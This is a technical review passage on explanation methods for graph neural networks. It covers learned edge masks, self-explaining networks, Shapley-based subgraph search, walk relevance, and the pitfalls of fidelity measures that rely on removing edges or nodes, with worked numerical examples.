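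He and colleagues also checked how often the sign condition holds on real data. They trained GCNs, GATs and GINs with one to five layers on eight datasets, then varied each edge's weight from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05. Only a small percentage of edge gradients changed sign when the networks labelled nodes, but almost all did when the networks labelled whole graphs. This means the second result doesn't apply to most edges in tasks such as MUTAG. The graph-labelling networks also used mean pooling and layer normalisation, so it's hard to tell whether the task or the design caused the sign changes. GNNExplainer still resembled Positive Gradients on these tasks. He and colleagues suggest that its penalties may lead it to keep the edges whose gradients are positive at full weight, even if the sign changes at lower weights.

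The theory is also limited because it mostly concerns linear networks with two classes and ignores how edges affect one another during training. The OR and AND functions from earlier show why these interactions matter. Under OR, where the output is min(1, a + b), both edge gradients are zero in the full graph (a = b = 1), so Positive Gradients keeps neither edge. GNNExplainer starts with both weights near ½ and can reach a + b = 1. The entropy penalty then drives one weight to 1 and the other to 0, leaving one sufficient edge. Under AND, where the output is max(0, a + b − 1), both gradients are 1 in the full graph, so Positive Gradients keeps both edges. But if GNNExplainer starts with both weights slightly below ½, both gradients are zero and the size penalty removes both edges.

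A GNNExplainer mask is therefore the same kind of explanation as a saliency map, but it combines edge gradients from many partly masked graphs, while a saliency map uses only the gradients of the original graph. This can help when the model's response has levelled off in the full graph, but it can also lead the optimisation into a region where the gradient is zero. The mask also loses information about gradient size, because edges with gradients of 0.1 and 10 can both end up with a weight of 1. He and colleagues suggest this may be why plain edge gradients outperform GNNExplainer on some real datasets. They leave explainers with a shared predictor, such as PGExplainer, to future work, so their results don't show that every learned mask reduces to gradients in this way.

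### Networks that learn their own mask

Self-explaining GNNs learn a mask while they learn to predict. An extractor gives each edge a weight, and another part of the network classifies the weighted graph. *Towards Inductive and Efficient Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues) adapts PGExplainer for this purpose by training it together with the GNN. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs, which differ mainly in what they add to the ordinary classification loss.

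| Network | Addition to the loss |
|---|---|
| GAT | None; its attention weights serve as edge scores |
| CAL | The unselected part should favour no class, and the selected part should still give the right label when combined with the unselected part of another graph |
| SMGNN | A penalty on the total edge weight, divided by the number of edges |
| GSAT | A penalty for edge probabilities that differ from a preset value |

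These networks make each prediction from the masked graph, which appears to guarantee faithful explanations. However, when Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) tested several of them in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, they found limitations in both the networks and the measures of faithfulness.

One difficulty is that an edge with a low weight still carries information. Schlichtkrull and colleagues examined a language network that learned a gate between 0 and 1 for every message during its normal training. Removing the messages with unusually low gates, 42% of the total, reduced the network's F1 score by 16.1%. GraphMask removed 96% of the messages and reduced the score by only 0.62%. The network's own gates mainly scaled the messages, so their values were a poor guide to which messages its predictions depended on.

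Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, identify another problem. Many self-explaining networks treat the attention weight α_e of edge e as the probability of including that edge, independently of the others. The weights then define a distribution over subgraphs, and the prediction should be the classifier's average output over that distribution:

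F(α) = Σ f(G_c) · ∏ α_e · ∏ (1 − α_e)

The sum covers every subgraph G_c. The first product covers the edges in G_c and the second covers the rest. For m edges, computing the sum requires 2^m runs of the classifier f. The networks instead run f once on the graph with fractional weights, the same shortcut GNNExplainer uses.

The two results are equal if f is linear in the edge weights, but Chen and colleagues prove that this fails even for a linear GNN with more than one layer. In the triangle with a tail, node 1's output after two layers was

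4x₁ + 4a₁₂x₂ + a₁₂²x₁ + a₁₂a₂₃x₃ + a₁₂a₂₄x₄.

With the original features and a probability of ½ for each edge, one run on the fractional graph gives 19.75, while the true average is 20.5. The difference comes from the a₁₂² term, which arises because a message crosses edge 1–2 twice. That edge is either present or absent, so a₁₂² averages ½, but squaring the average weight gives ¼. A nonlinear classifier can produce a much larger error. Chen and colleagues illustrate a case where the average over subgraphs favours "house" but the classifier predicts "cycle" from the fractional graph.

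They also found that predictions from existing networks responded only weakly to small changes in the supposedly important subgraph. Their alternative, GMT, samples random subgraphs during training and averages the classifier's outputs. It then trains a new classifier on the extractor's weights without sampling, so the finished network doesn't need many runs per prediction.

### Explaining the explanation

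If a self-explaining network has found the part of a graph that matters, it should select the same part when given its own explanation as input. Earlier work found that all four designs in the table above can fail this test. On BA-2Motifs, most of the edges whose scores changed were outside the planted motif.

Tai and colleagues trace the changes to message passing. The extractor scores an edge from the representations of its endpoints, which depend on messages from other nodes. Masking the graph changes these messages, so the scores can change even though the network's weights stay the same.

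They propose that some scores remain stable because training gives certain edges a lasting positive or negative signal, while the scores of other edges depend on their surroundings. They suggest that the stable signals may come from the features of an edge's endpoints, but that can't be the explanation on BA-2Motifs, where every node starts with the same features and only the surrounding structure distinguishes edges. Motif edges may be stable there because the edges around them also keep high weights.

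Tai and colleagues support their account with an experiment on SMGNN, measuring how strongly the change in an edge's score correlated with the average change in its neighbours' scores. With a mild size penalty, the correlation was higher for edges outside the motif than inside it. As the penalty grew, scores inside the motif also came to depend on those of neighbouring edges. At the strongest setting, the correlation could be higher inside the motif than outside, and accuracy fell from about 95–97% to 81%. Too strong a penalty can therefore destabilise the most important parts of the explanation.

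They use the instability to correct the explanation. If an edge scores m₁ on the first pass and m₂ on the second, its new score is

max(0, (1 − η|m₁ − m₂|) · m₁),

where η sets the strength of the correction. With η = 1, an edge whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 gets a new score of 0.36, while an edge that scores 0.8 both times keeps its 0.8. The correction adds about 4–6% to the computing cost. It improved agreement with the reference explanations in all 16 combinations of four networks and four datasets, by up to 3.9 percentage points.

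The effect on faithfulness was mixed. For GAT on Mutagenicity, for example, faithfulness worsened from 0.37% to 1.22% on a measure of how much the prediction changes when only the explanation is kept. Tai and colleagues attribute such results partly to distribution shift, since the corrected masks differ from those the classifier saw in training. Consistency also can't establish faithfulness on its own, because a network that gave every edge a weight of 1 would reproduce its explanation perfectly without identifying which edges matter.

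## Scoring whole subgraphs

Learned masks give each edge its own weight, but as the OR and AND examples showed, separate weights don't determine how much a group of edges or nodes matters as a whole. Other explainers score the group directly. Some run the network many times, with and without a candidate subgraph. Others run it once, divide the prediction among the routes information took through the graph, and add up the shares of the routes that stay inside the subgraph.

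### Pruning one node at a time

SubgraphX, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2021, starts with the whole graph and removes nodes one by one. If a removal splits the graph, the method keeps only the largest piece, so every candidate subgraph is connected. It stops removing nodes when the number left falls to a limit set by the user.

There are far too many orders in which to prune a 25-atom molecule, so SubgraphX uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play Go. The root of the search tree is the full graph, each branch removes one node, and the leaves are subgraphs small enough to serve as explanations. At each step, the search takes the branch with the highest value of

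Q + λR · √N / (1 + C).

R is the score of the subgraph that the branch leads to, and Q is the average score of the leaves reached through that branch so far. C is the number of times the search has taken the branch, and N is the sum of C over all branches at that point. The constant λ was 5 or 10 in the experiments.

The second term favors branches the search has rarely tried. Suppose the search has taken one branch with R = 0.5 eight times and another with R = 0.4 once. With λ = 5, the second term is 0.83 for the first branch and 3.0 for the second. Q is an average of differences between probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1 and can't make up that gap. The search therefore tries the second branch next.

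Yuan and colleagues made 20 trips from root to leaf for each graph and considered at most 12 nodes for removal at each step. On 50 molecules, considering the nodes with the fewest neighbours took 107 seconds per molecule and gave explanations with a fidelity of 0.66, while considering those with the most neighbours took 22 seconds and gave 0.61. Removing a well-connected atom often cuts off a whole section of the molecule, which shortens the search but skips many candidate subgraphs.

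### A subgraph as one player

The simplest score for a candidate would be the network's prediction from that subgraph alone. Yuan and colleagues rejected this because it ignores how the candidate interacts with the rest of the graph, and used a Shapley value instead. The candidate Gᵢ is a single player, however many nodes it contains, and every other node is a player of its own. If P is the set of players and f is the predicted probability of the class, the score is

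φ(Gᵢ) = Σ_S [ |S|! (|P| − |S| − 1)! / |P|! ] · [ f(S ∪ Gᵢ) − f(S) ].

The sum covers every coalition S of the other players. The first bracket is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before the candidate, and the second is what the candidate adds to S.

One example is a network that outputs 1 if at least one complete nitro group is present and 0 otherwise, applied to p-dinitrobenzene, a carbon ring with nitro groups on opposite sides. The candidate subgraph is one of these groups. It adds 1 to the output unless all three atoms of the other group have already joined, which happens in a quarter of the orders. The ring's carbons don't affect the output, so the candidate's Shapley value is ¾. The network outputs 1 for the candidate alone, and removing the candidate from the full molecule changes the output by 0. The Shapley value lies between these because it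 averages over every possible context.

The other nitro group also scores ¾ when it is the candidate, so the two scores add up to 1.5, although the output is only 1. Shapley values add up to the total within one game, and Yuan and colleagues cite this property in support of their score. But SubgraphX sets up a new game for each candidate, so the scores can rank candidates but aren't shares of the prediction.

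The number of coalitions doubles with each extra player, so SubgraphX takes two shortcuts. It limits the players to nodes within L steps of the candidate, where L is the number of layers in the network, on the grounds that the candidate interacts mostly with those. It also samples 100 coalitions and averages the differences instead of computing the full sum. Each sample takes two runs of the network, so scoring one candidate takes 200 runs and scoring 12 takes 2,400.

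SubgraphX leaves a node out of a coalition by setting its features to zero. It keeps the node and its edges in place because GNNs are sensitive to changes in structure, so an omitted node can still relay messages. In the triangle with a tail, node 1's output was 5x₁ + 4x₂ + x₃ + x₄, with features of 3, 2, 4 and 8. Nodes 3 and 4 together add 12 to this output whether or not the coalition includes node 2, although all their information travels through node 2.

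Their Input×Gradient scores also sum to 12. For any network whose output is linear in the node features, a subgraph's Shapley score equals the sum of its scores in a simple saliency map. The game adds information only where the network is nonlinear, and it can't detect two edges that matter only together, because it never removes edges.

### Time and fidelity

Yuan and colleagues measured the computing time on 50 molecules, averaging 25 atoms each, from BBBP, a dataset labelled by whether a compound can cross the blood-brain barrier. The network was a three-layer GCN. They defined fidelity as the average fall in the predicted probability when the features of the highlighted atoms are set to zero.

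| Method | Time per molecule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search, every coalition enumerated | Over 10 hours | Not available |
| Tree search, all nodes as players, 1,000 samples | 865.4 s | 0.53 |
| SubgraphX | 77.8 s | 0.55 |
| GNNExplainer | 16.2 s | 0.19 |
| PGExplainer | 0.02 s, after 362 s of training | 0.18 |

SubgraphX's fidelity is about three times that of the other two explainers. Yuan and colleagues describe it as "300% higher", which would mean four times as high. At these speeds, SubgraphX needs about 65 minutes for all 50 molecules, compared with 13.5 minutes for GNNExplainer and 6 minutes for PGExplainer, including its training.

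Part of the gap comes from the set-up. SubgraphX searches for nodes whose features matter when set to zero, and the test also sets node features to zero. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer learn weights for edges, so Yuan and colleagues used the endpoints of the important edges as the important nodes. SubgraphX had the highest fidelity in five of six comparisons across datasets and networks, with PGExplainer slightly ahead on BA-Shapes. But none of these experiments included a saliency map, so we can't tell from them whether a long search finds better subgraphs than a single backward pass would.

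Yuan and colleagues also credit their shortcuts with making the search 11 times as fast as the version that includes all nodes as players. That version drew ten times as many samples, which probably accounts for most of the difference. The comparison is better evidence that using fewer players did no harm, since fidelity was about the same.

### How far apart nodes can interact

The limit of L steps is an approximation, because two nodes up to 2L steps apart can interact at a third node between them. For example, in a path a–b–c where every node has the feature 1, a one-layer network could give each node the value max(0, sum of its neighbours' features − 1) and output the total. Node b gets 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, the other two get 0, and the output is 1. This output requires both a and c, so a's Shapley value is ½. But c is two steps from a, beyond the one-step limit, so SubgraphX leaves c out of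 the game and sets its feature to zero in every run, which reduces a's score to 0.

The readout can connect nodes that are even further apart. In p-dinitrobenzene, five bonds separate the two nitrogen atoms, so with a three-layer network neither nitro group is a player in the other's game. Each would therefore score 1 instead of ¾. The networks that Yuan and colleagues trained on molecules used the maximum over all nodes as their readout, which can produce this kind of OR.

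*Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) proves that distance can rule out an interaction, provided that the readout adds or averages the node values and a single linear layer turns the result into the output. The output is then a sum of one term per node, and each term depends only on nodes within L steps of that node. A set of nodes can therefore have a joint effect only if some node lies within L steps of all of them.

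The paper defines this joint effect as the Möbius interaction of the set S:

m(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · ν(T)

Here ν(T) is the output when only the nodes in T keep their features. For two nodes, m is the same difference that gave −1 for OR and +1 for AND. In general, m(S) measures what S contributes beyond the contributions of its smaller subsets. Summing m over all subsets of T gives ν(T), and a node's Shapley value is the sum of m(S)/|S| over all sets S that contain it.

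The paper's algorithm, GraphSHAP-IQ, skips every set whose interaction must be zero and runs the network once for each remaining set. The number of runs this avoids depends on the shape of the graph, as a count for 25 nodes shows.

| Graph | Runs, 1 layer | Runs, 2 layers | Runs, 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path of 25 nodes | 96 | 352 | 1,280 |
| Star with 24 outer nodes | 33,554,432 | 33,554,432 | 33,554,432 |

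Checking every set takes 2²⁵ = 33,554,432 runs. The algorithm avoids almost all of them on the path but none on the star, where every other node is one step from the centre. Molecules are more like the path. For one 30-atom molecule from Mutagenicity, GraphSHAP-IQ needed 7,693 runs instead of more than a billion. On that dataset, it typically reduced the number of runs by a factor of about 100,000 for one-layer networks, 10,000 for two layers and 100 for three.

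Exact computation becomes infeasible when graphs are dense or networks are deep. A neighbourhood of 23 nodes requires more than eight million runs, and for larger neighbourhoods the reported number of runs in the experiments is only an upper bound. In such cases, GraphSHAP-IQ can approximate the result by ignoring interactions above a chosen size.

The condition on the readout also matters in practice. When the researchers added a two-layer perceptron after the pooling step of a two-layer GCN, interactions appeared between atoms that were too far apart to interact under a linear readout. The networks with linear and perceptron readouts performed about equally well, and the small interactions highlighted NO₂ in both. The researchers warn that SubgraphX, MAGE and similar methods implicitly treat such distant interactions as negligible.

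These exact values explain only the network's score for a class before it is converted to a probability, because that conversion isn't linear. They also depend on how GraphSHAP-IQ masks nodes. It replaces a masked node's features with the graph's average, so, like PGM-Explainer, it would need a different replacement on BA-2Motifs.

Where the method works, it gives some of the clearest evidence that nodes can matter as a group. In a 21-atom molecule containing a benzene ring, the largest positive interaction was the six-way interaction among the ring's carbons, which six separate scores could not show. A two-layer network with a linear readout couldn't produce this interaction, because no atom in the ring is within two bonds of all six. These are individual examples, though. Limited reach is also not unique to graphs, and the paper suggests that its results could extend to convolutional networks,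 whose units also respond to only part of the input.

### Cheaper searches

SubgraphX uses most of its running time to score candidates it then discards. EiG-Search, by Lu and colleagues, replaces the search tree with a ranked list of edges. It scores each edge by deleting it and measuring how far the output falls. Then it tests the top two edges, the top three and so on, and returns the set with the best result. A graph with m edges requires roughly 3m runs of the network. On the Mutagenicity dataset, EiG-Search took 0.14 seconds per explanation on average, compared with 420 seconds for SubgraphX.

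Lu and colleagues call the edge scores "linear gradients", but He and colleagues prove that for a single edge of an unweighted graph they are the same as occlusion, which measures how the output changes when that edge is deleted. EiG-Search therefore has the same difficulty with redundant causes as single deletions had in the OR example. If either nitro group in p-dinitrobenzene is enough for the network's prediction, all the bonds score zero and their ranking is arbitrary.

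Its more original step is choosing the size of each explanation separately. Lu and colleagues point out that a molecule with two nitro groups needs a larger explanation than a molecule with one, whereas most explainers use a fixed size or a fixed share of the graph. Adding the same size search to five other methods, including gradients, Grad-CAM and GNNExplainer, improved all of them. Some improvement was to be expected, because the search picks the size that maximises the fidelity measure used in the evaluation.

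*FSX* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Shapley game but limits it to fewer nodes. Its explainer weakens one message at a time, multiplying it by a factor below 1 in a single layer, and records how much the output changes. It then selects the 20% of messages with the largest effects and plays the game only among the nodes that send or receive them. Coalitions that contain more of these messages get more weight, so the resulting node scores are not true Shapley values.

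The text describes the first stage as a single forward pass, but the published algorithm runs the network once for every edge in every layer. For a molecule with 26 bonds and a three-layer network, that is 156 runs if each direction of a bond counts separately. In a linear network, weakening a message changes the output in proportion to the gradient for that edge in that layer, so one backward pass would give the same ranking. Feng and colleagues report higher fidelity and shorter running times than four other explainers, but they did not compare FSX with SubgraphX or any gradient method.

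### From nodes to walks

*Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) presents a different approach that avoids running the network on altered graphs. A GNN uses the adjacency matrix in every layer, so in a network with L layers, each piece of information crosses L connections in turn, and the network multiplies their weights together. Ordinary gradients treat these connections one at a time. This method instead assigns relevance to whole walks, where a walk lists the node that the information occupies at each layer.

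In the triangle with a tail, each layer doubled a node's own value and added its neighbours' values. Node 1's output of 35 is the sum of contributions from six walks. Information can also stay at a node for a layer, because each node's own value contributes to its next one.

| Walk | Calculation | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 → 1 | 2 × 2 × 3 | 12 |
| 2 → 1 → 1 | 1 × 2 × 2 | 4 |
| 1 → 2 → 1 | 1 × 1 × 3 | 3 |
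| 2 → 2 → 1 | 2 × 1 × 2 | 4 |
| 3 → 2 → 1 | 1 × 1 × 4 | 4 |
| 4 → 2 → 1 | 1 × 1 × 8 | 8 |

The second and fourth walks both carry node 2's value across the edge 1–2, one in the first layer and the other in the second, but an edge score can't capture this difference.

For a real network, Schnake and colleagues give two ways to compute a walk's relevance. GNN-GI applies Input×Gradient one layer at a time, starting from the last. At each step, it multiplies the connection's weight by its gradient and treats the result as a new output. Bias terms can leave part of the prediction unassigned, and gradients in deep networks are noisy. GNN-LRP therefore replaces each of these steps with the proportional division used in layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). One common version replaces each weight w in this division with w + γ · max(0, w), so a larger γ gives positive contributions more influence.

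The distinction between graph and image techniques is not very sharp for GNN-LRP. It builds on LRP, which was already an established method for ordinary neural networks. Schnake and colleagues applied GNN-LRP to models of sentences and molecules, and also to an image classifier by treating the pixel grid as a graph.

### Eight walks in one backward pass

GNN-LRP scores a subgraph by adding up the relevances of all the walks that stay inside it. In the table above, the subgraph with nodes 1, 2 and 3 scores 27, the total relevance of every walk except 4 → 2 → 1. The number of walks grows exponentially with the number of layers. A subgraph of five fully connected nodes contains up to 625 walks in a three-layer network and up to 390,625 in a seven-layer one.

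In *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2022), Xiong, Schnake and colleagues showed how to compute the total without listing the walks. Their method, sGNN-LRP, uses the rule ab + ac = a(b + c), so walks with the same later steps can share the calculation for those steps.

A three-node graph is enough to show this. Remove node 4 from the example, which leaves the path 1–2–3 with features 3, 2 and 4, and let the network output the sum of all the final node values. After one layer the nodes hold 8, 11 and 10, and after two they hold 27, 40 and 31, so the output is 98. The subgraph to score consists of nodes 1 and 2. It contains eight walks:

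| Walk | Relevance | Walk | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 → 1 | 12 | 2 → 2 → 2 | 8 |
| 1 → 1 → 2 | 6 | 2 → 2 → 1 | 4 |
| 1 → 2 → 1 | 3 | 2 → 1 → 2 | 2 |
| 1 → 2 → 2 | 6 | 2 → 1 → 1 | 4 |

They add up to 45. The single backward pass starts from the final values and propagates relevance back one layer at a time, discarding any that reaches node 3.

| Stage | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
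| Final values | 27 | 40 | 31 (discarded) |
| One layer back | 16 + 8 = 24 | 11 + 22 = 33 | 10 (discarded) |
| Input | 18 + 9 = 27 | 6 + 12 = 18 | 12 (discarded) |

Node 1's final value was 2 × 8 + 11 = 27, so the pass sends 16 back to node 1 and 11 to node 2. Node 2's final value was 2 × 11 + 8 + 10 = 40, so the pass sends 22 back to node 2 and 8 to node 1, and drops the 10 that came from node 3, which is outside the subgraph. Node 1 now has 16 + 8 = 24 and node 2 has 11 + 22 = 33. The next step divides these in the same way, according to how the first layer produced the 8 and the 11, and leaves 27 and 18 at the input, which again add up to 45. The 24 in the middle row already combines every route from node 1 to the end that stays inside the subgraph, so the pass doesn't have to follow those routes separately.

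For a subgraph with |S| nodes, the cost falls from the order of |S|^L to L · |S|². The difference was large in tests with five-node subgraphs of BA-2Motifs:

| Layers in the GIN | Adding up walks | sGNN-LRP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.22 s | 0.004 s |
| 5 | 6.1 s | 0.006 s |
| 7 | 142 s | 0.010 s |

Adding two layers should multiply the number of walks by 25, and the time to sum the walks rose by factors of 27 and 23. On this dataset, sGNN-LRP took about as long as computing a gradient heat map.

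### What the walk score measures

In a linear network without biases, like the one in the example, a subgraph's walk score equals the network's output when run on the subgraph alone. For nodes 1 and 2, both are 45. In a nonlinear network the two can differ, because GNN-LRP distributes only the relevance present when the network processes the full graph. For example, if a node computes max(0, x_a − x_b) with x_a = 1 and x_b = 2, the output is 0, so there is no relevance to distribute and node a scores 0. Without b, the network would output 1.

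SubgraphX depends on the network's response to graphs with blanked-out nodes, which may look unlike anything in its training data. Walk scores avoid this problem because they don't use such graphs, but for the same reason, a high walk score doesn't guarantee that the subgraph is sufficient for the prediction.

Xiong and colleagues raise another objection to the original definition: it ignores every walk that steps outside the subgraph, even once. They propose counting those walks too, multiplied by α for each node outside, where α is between 0 and 1. Walks that lie entirely outside the subgraph still count for nothing. In the three-node example, walks with one node outside add up to 21 and walks with two add up to 16, so the score of nodes 1 and 2 is

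45 + 21α + 16α².

With α = 0, this gives 45, the output that nodes 1 and 2 produce alone. With α = 1, it gives 82, because removing them leaves only node 3 and reduces the output from 98 to 16. α therefore determines whether the score measures how sufficient the subgraph is or how much the prediction depends on it.

In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, the best α for finding the planted motifs in BA-2Motifs was close to 0. The nodes outside a motif in that dataset are random, so walks through them add no useful information. On MUTAG and on Graph-SST2, which represents sentences as graphs, larger values sometimes ranked the nodes better. With the best α for each method, sGNN-LRP outperformed GNNExplainer, gradient heat maps and Grad-CAM in six of eight comparisons. This comparison is favourable because someone explaining a new prediction wouldn't know the best α in advance.

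A fast score also doesn't reduce the number of candidate subgraphs. Xiong and colleagues ranked nodes with a greedy search, which starts with no nodes and repeatedly adds the one that raises the score most. Ranking all the nodes of a 25-node graph this way requires computing 325 scores, but the search can miss a group whose members contribute nothing until all of them are present.

### Finding the best walk

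Sometimes a single walk, or route through the graph, is the whole explanation, such as the chain of contacts through which an infection reached someone. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2023 conference paper, 2026 preprint) looks for the most relevant walks without checking them all. It adapts an algorithm for finding the most probable sequence of states in a chain of random events. The adapted version works backwards through the layers and keeps only the best continuation from each point.

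The algorithm is exact for walks between individual neurons, once it has dealt with negative relevances. But a node usually holds many neurons, and the relevance of a walk between nodes is the sum over all the neuron routes inside it. Many weak neuron routes can add up to a strong walk, so the most relevant neuron route may not follow the most relevant walk. The paper's method for nodes, AMP-ave, addresses this by averaging over the neurons at each step, which makes it approximate.

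He and colleagues avoid the averaging with an algorithm that carries one gradient per neuron along the best route found so far and combines the gradients only to compare scores. They tested it on the same infection task they had used for GNNExplainer, with random graphs of 1,000 nodes, 50 of them infected. For nodes with a unique shortest infection path, the algorithm recovered that path 99.07% of the time, compared with 91.12% for AMP-ave. Both took about eight seconds.

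The search keeps only one continuation per node, so it can discard the best walk, although they describe it as exact. Suppose node B holds two numbers, 3 and 2. Three neighbours each contributed 1 to the first number, and a fourth contributed all of the second. Information can continue from B through node C, which uses only the first number, or node D, which uses only the second.

| Continuation | Total from all of B's neighbours | Best single walk |
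|---|---|---|
| Through C | 3 | 1 |
| Through D | 2 | 2 |

The algorithm compares the totals, keeps C and returns a walk worth 1, even though a walk through D is worth 2. This doesn't happen if each node holds one number and all contributions are positive, because the same continuation is then best for every neighbour.

The 99.07% is still a clear improvement over averaging, without extra computation. But it measures agreement with the true infection path, not with the walk with the highest relevance in the network. The network classified every node in the test graph correctly, so it had probably learned to follow those paths, but a missed path could mean either that the search made an error or that the network relied on something else.

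## What happens when part of a graph is removed

GNNExplainer, SubgraphX and many other explainers weaken or remove parts of a graph and record how the prediction changes. Most tests of explanations do the same, so an unreliable removal method can distort both an explanation and its evaluation. Computing gradients or walk scores doesn't alter the graph, but researchers usually evaluate these explanations by removal too.

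### Fidelity and sparsity

Let S be the explanation, G ∖ S the graph without it, and p the probability that the network assigns to the class it predicted for the full graph G. The standard measures, averaged over many graphs, are

Fidelity⁺ = p(G) − p(G ∖ S)

Fidelity⁻ = p(G) − p(S)

Sparsity = 1 − |S| / |G|

where |S| and |G| count edges or nodes. A high fidelity⁺ means that the prediction depends on the explanation. A fidelity⁻ near zero means that the explanation is enough to produce the prediction. For example, suppose a network gives a molecule with 20 bonds a probability of 0.9. The probability is 0.3 without the five highlighted bonds and 0.8 with those five alone. Fidelity⁺ is then 0.6, fidelity⁻ is 0.1 and sparsity is 0.75.

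Neither fidelity score means much unless the explanation's sparsity is also known. An explanation that includes the whole graph has a perfect fidelity⁻ of 0, and Tai and colleagues point out that explanations with many redundant edges can score better on this measure. Yuan and colleagues therefore compared explainers at similar sparsity.

*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) describes a characterization score, the weighted harmonic mean of fidelity⁺ and 1 − fidelity⁻. With equal weights, the score for the molecule above is 0.72. The score penalises short explanations when causes are redundant. If a network needs only one of a molecule's two nitro groups, and either will do, highlighting one group gives a fidelity⁻ of 0 and a fidelity⁺ of 0, so the score is 0, whereas highlighting both groups gives a score of 1.

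### Greying out a pixel, deleting an edge

Researchers test saliency maps on photographs by greying out pixels in order of importance. Baldassarre and Azizpour argue that this works because images are redundant, so changing one pixel hardly affects what a picture shows. Graphs are less redundant, and replacing one atom or bond can turn a molecule into a different substance or an invalid molecule. Baldassarre and Azizpour found no automatic way to remove atoms by importance and still get valid molecules. In their one example, they chose the edits by hand, turning single carbon–oxygen bonds into double bonds and removing oxygen atoms, so that each step gave a valid and less soluble molecule.

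Deleting an edge can also change the weight of the remaining edges. Suppose a node averages messages of 4, 1 and 1 from its neighbours, which gives 2. We can remove a neighbour's message by deleting the edge, or by keeping the edge and setting the message to zero.

| Message removed | Mean after deleting the edge | Mean after setting the message to zero |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| The 4 | 1 | 0.67 |
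| One of the 1s | 2.5 | 1.67 |

Deleting a neighbour with a value of 1 raises the mean, because the other two messages now have weights of ½ instead of ⅓. Setting the same message to zero lowers the mean. The two procedures therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether this neighbour raised or lowered the mean. Greying out a pixel doesn't cause this problem in an ordinary convolutional filter, because the filter's other weights stay the same.

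In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) prove that the two procedures give the same result if zero messages never affect the aggregate and the weights on messages don't depend on which edges are present. A GIN, which sums its messages, meets both conditions. Averaging violates the first condition, while the scaling in a GCN and the attention in a GAT violate the second.

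They then tested how much this matters in practice by using integrated gradients to rank each graph's edges twice, once for deletion and once for silenced messages. They evaluated both rankings under both procedures, removing up to half of the edges. For GINs, the procedures agreed to within 0.00001 on all nine datasets. For GCNs and a newer version of GAT, 11 combinations of dataset and network gave reportable results. In nine of them, each ranking scored higher under the procedure it was computed for.

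A benchmark can therefore give an explainer a higher score just because both remove parts of the graph in the same way. This strengthens the earlier doubt about SubgraphX's large lead in fidelity. The effect was less consistent for GNNExplainer, where each mask did better under its own procedure in only four of the 11 combinations. Di Mauro and colleagues don't call either procedure correct. Deletion suits questions about the graph, such as what the network would predict if two people were not friends, while silencing suits questions about the network, such as whether it uses the message passed between them.

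Removing a node involves a similar choice. As the triangle with a tail showed, deleting a node removes its own contribution and also stops it relaying information from other nodes. Setting its features to zero, as SubgraphX does, removes only its own contribution.

But setting features to zero is not always neutral. Every node in BA-2Motifs has features of 1, so a node with features of 0 is as unlike the training data as a missing edge might be. In a molecule, an atom with zeros for every atom type belongs to no element.

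### Predictions on unfamiliar graphs

These difficulties contribute to distribution shift, the difference between the altered graphs used in a test and the graphs the network was trained on. If a prediction changes after part of a graph is removed, the network may have lost important evidence, or it may just perform badly on an unfamiliar graph. Tai and colleagues caution that a poor fidelity score can have either cause.

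*GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) illustrates the problem with a toxic molecule. When the researchers gave the network only the fragments that explained the molecule's toxicity, the network's internal representations of them looked more like those of non-toxic molecules, and it classified them as non-toxic. The researchers also graded artificial explanations by how well each preserved the prediction. Randomly chosen edges got the best grade on BA-2Motifs, and an explanation that reversed the reference scores got the best grade on graphs made from handwritten digits. A network may not use the reference edges, so a low grade for them could be correct, but it is hard to see why random edges should get the best grade.

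According to *NICE*, better explanations alone will not remove the shift. Its experiments masked graphs using the reference explanations, which ruled out explainer error, but the network's representations still moved away from those of the original graphs. The paper attributes this to masks that shrink messages by multiplying them by numbers below 1.

It measures the scale of a layer as the average squared length of its messages. Suppose a mask multiplies the message on edge e by ρ_e, and that edge carries a share η_e of the layer's scale. The layer then keeps the fraction

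1 − Σ (1 − ρ_e²) · η_e

of its original scale. If a mask halves the message on an edge that carries 40% of the scale, this is 1 − (1 − ¼) × 0.4 = 0.7. The layer keeps at most 70% of its scale, and less if the mask weakens other edges too. Three such layers give 0.7³, or about 34%. The proof considers one layer at a time and holds its incoming node values fixed, so 34% is a product of separate ratios and not a strict limit for a real network. Measurements on GCNs and GINs did show smaller messages under masking, with the gap persisting or widening in later layers.

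Smaller messages are a natural result of suppressing an edge, as the paper acknowledges. But they make the result ambiguous, because the prediction may change through the loss of that edge's information or through the smaller values that reach later layers. NICE therefore replaces messages with noise of equal size:

√ρ · m + √(1 − ρ) · ε

Here m is the original message and ε is a vector of the same length in a random direction. The message is intact at ρ = 1 and pure noise at ρ = 0. The average squared length is ρ|m|² + (1 − ρ)|m|² = |m|² for any ρ, because the random directions cancel out on average. A mask of ½ would shorten a message of length 5 to 2.5, whereas this mixture keeps its typical length at 5.

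To explain a prediction, NICE learns a value of ρ for each edge, preserving the prediction while restoring as little of the original messages as possible. It then scores the edges with an adaptation of integrated gradients, adding up gradients along the path from pure noise to the learned values. Noise can itself introduce evidence if a random message resembles a meaningful one, so NICE averages over 16 samples by default.

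The paper compares masking and noise on two tasks with molecules. It measures how far support for the original prediction fell, on a normalised scale.

| Task | Edges kept intact | Masking | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the molecule have more than four rings? | Reference explanation | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| | Random | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Does it have a ring of more than six atoms? | Reference explanation | 0.36 | 0.14 |
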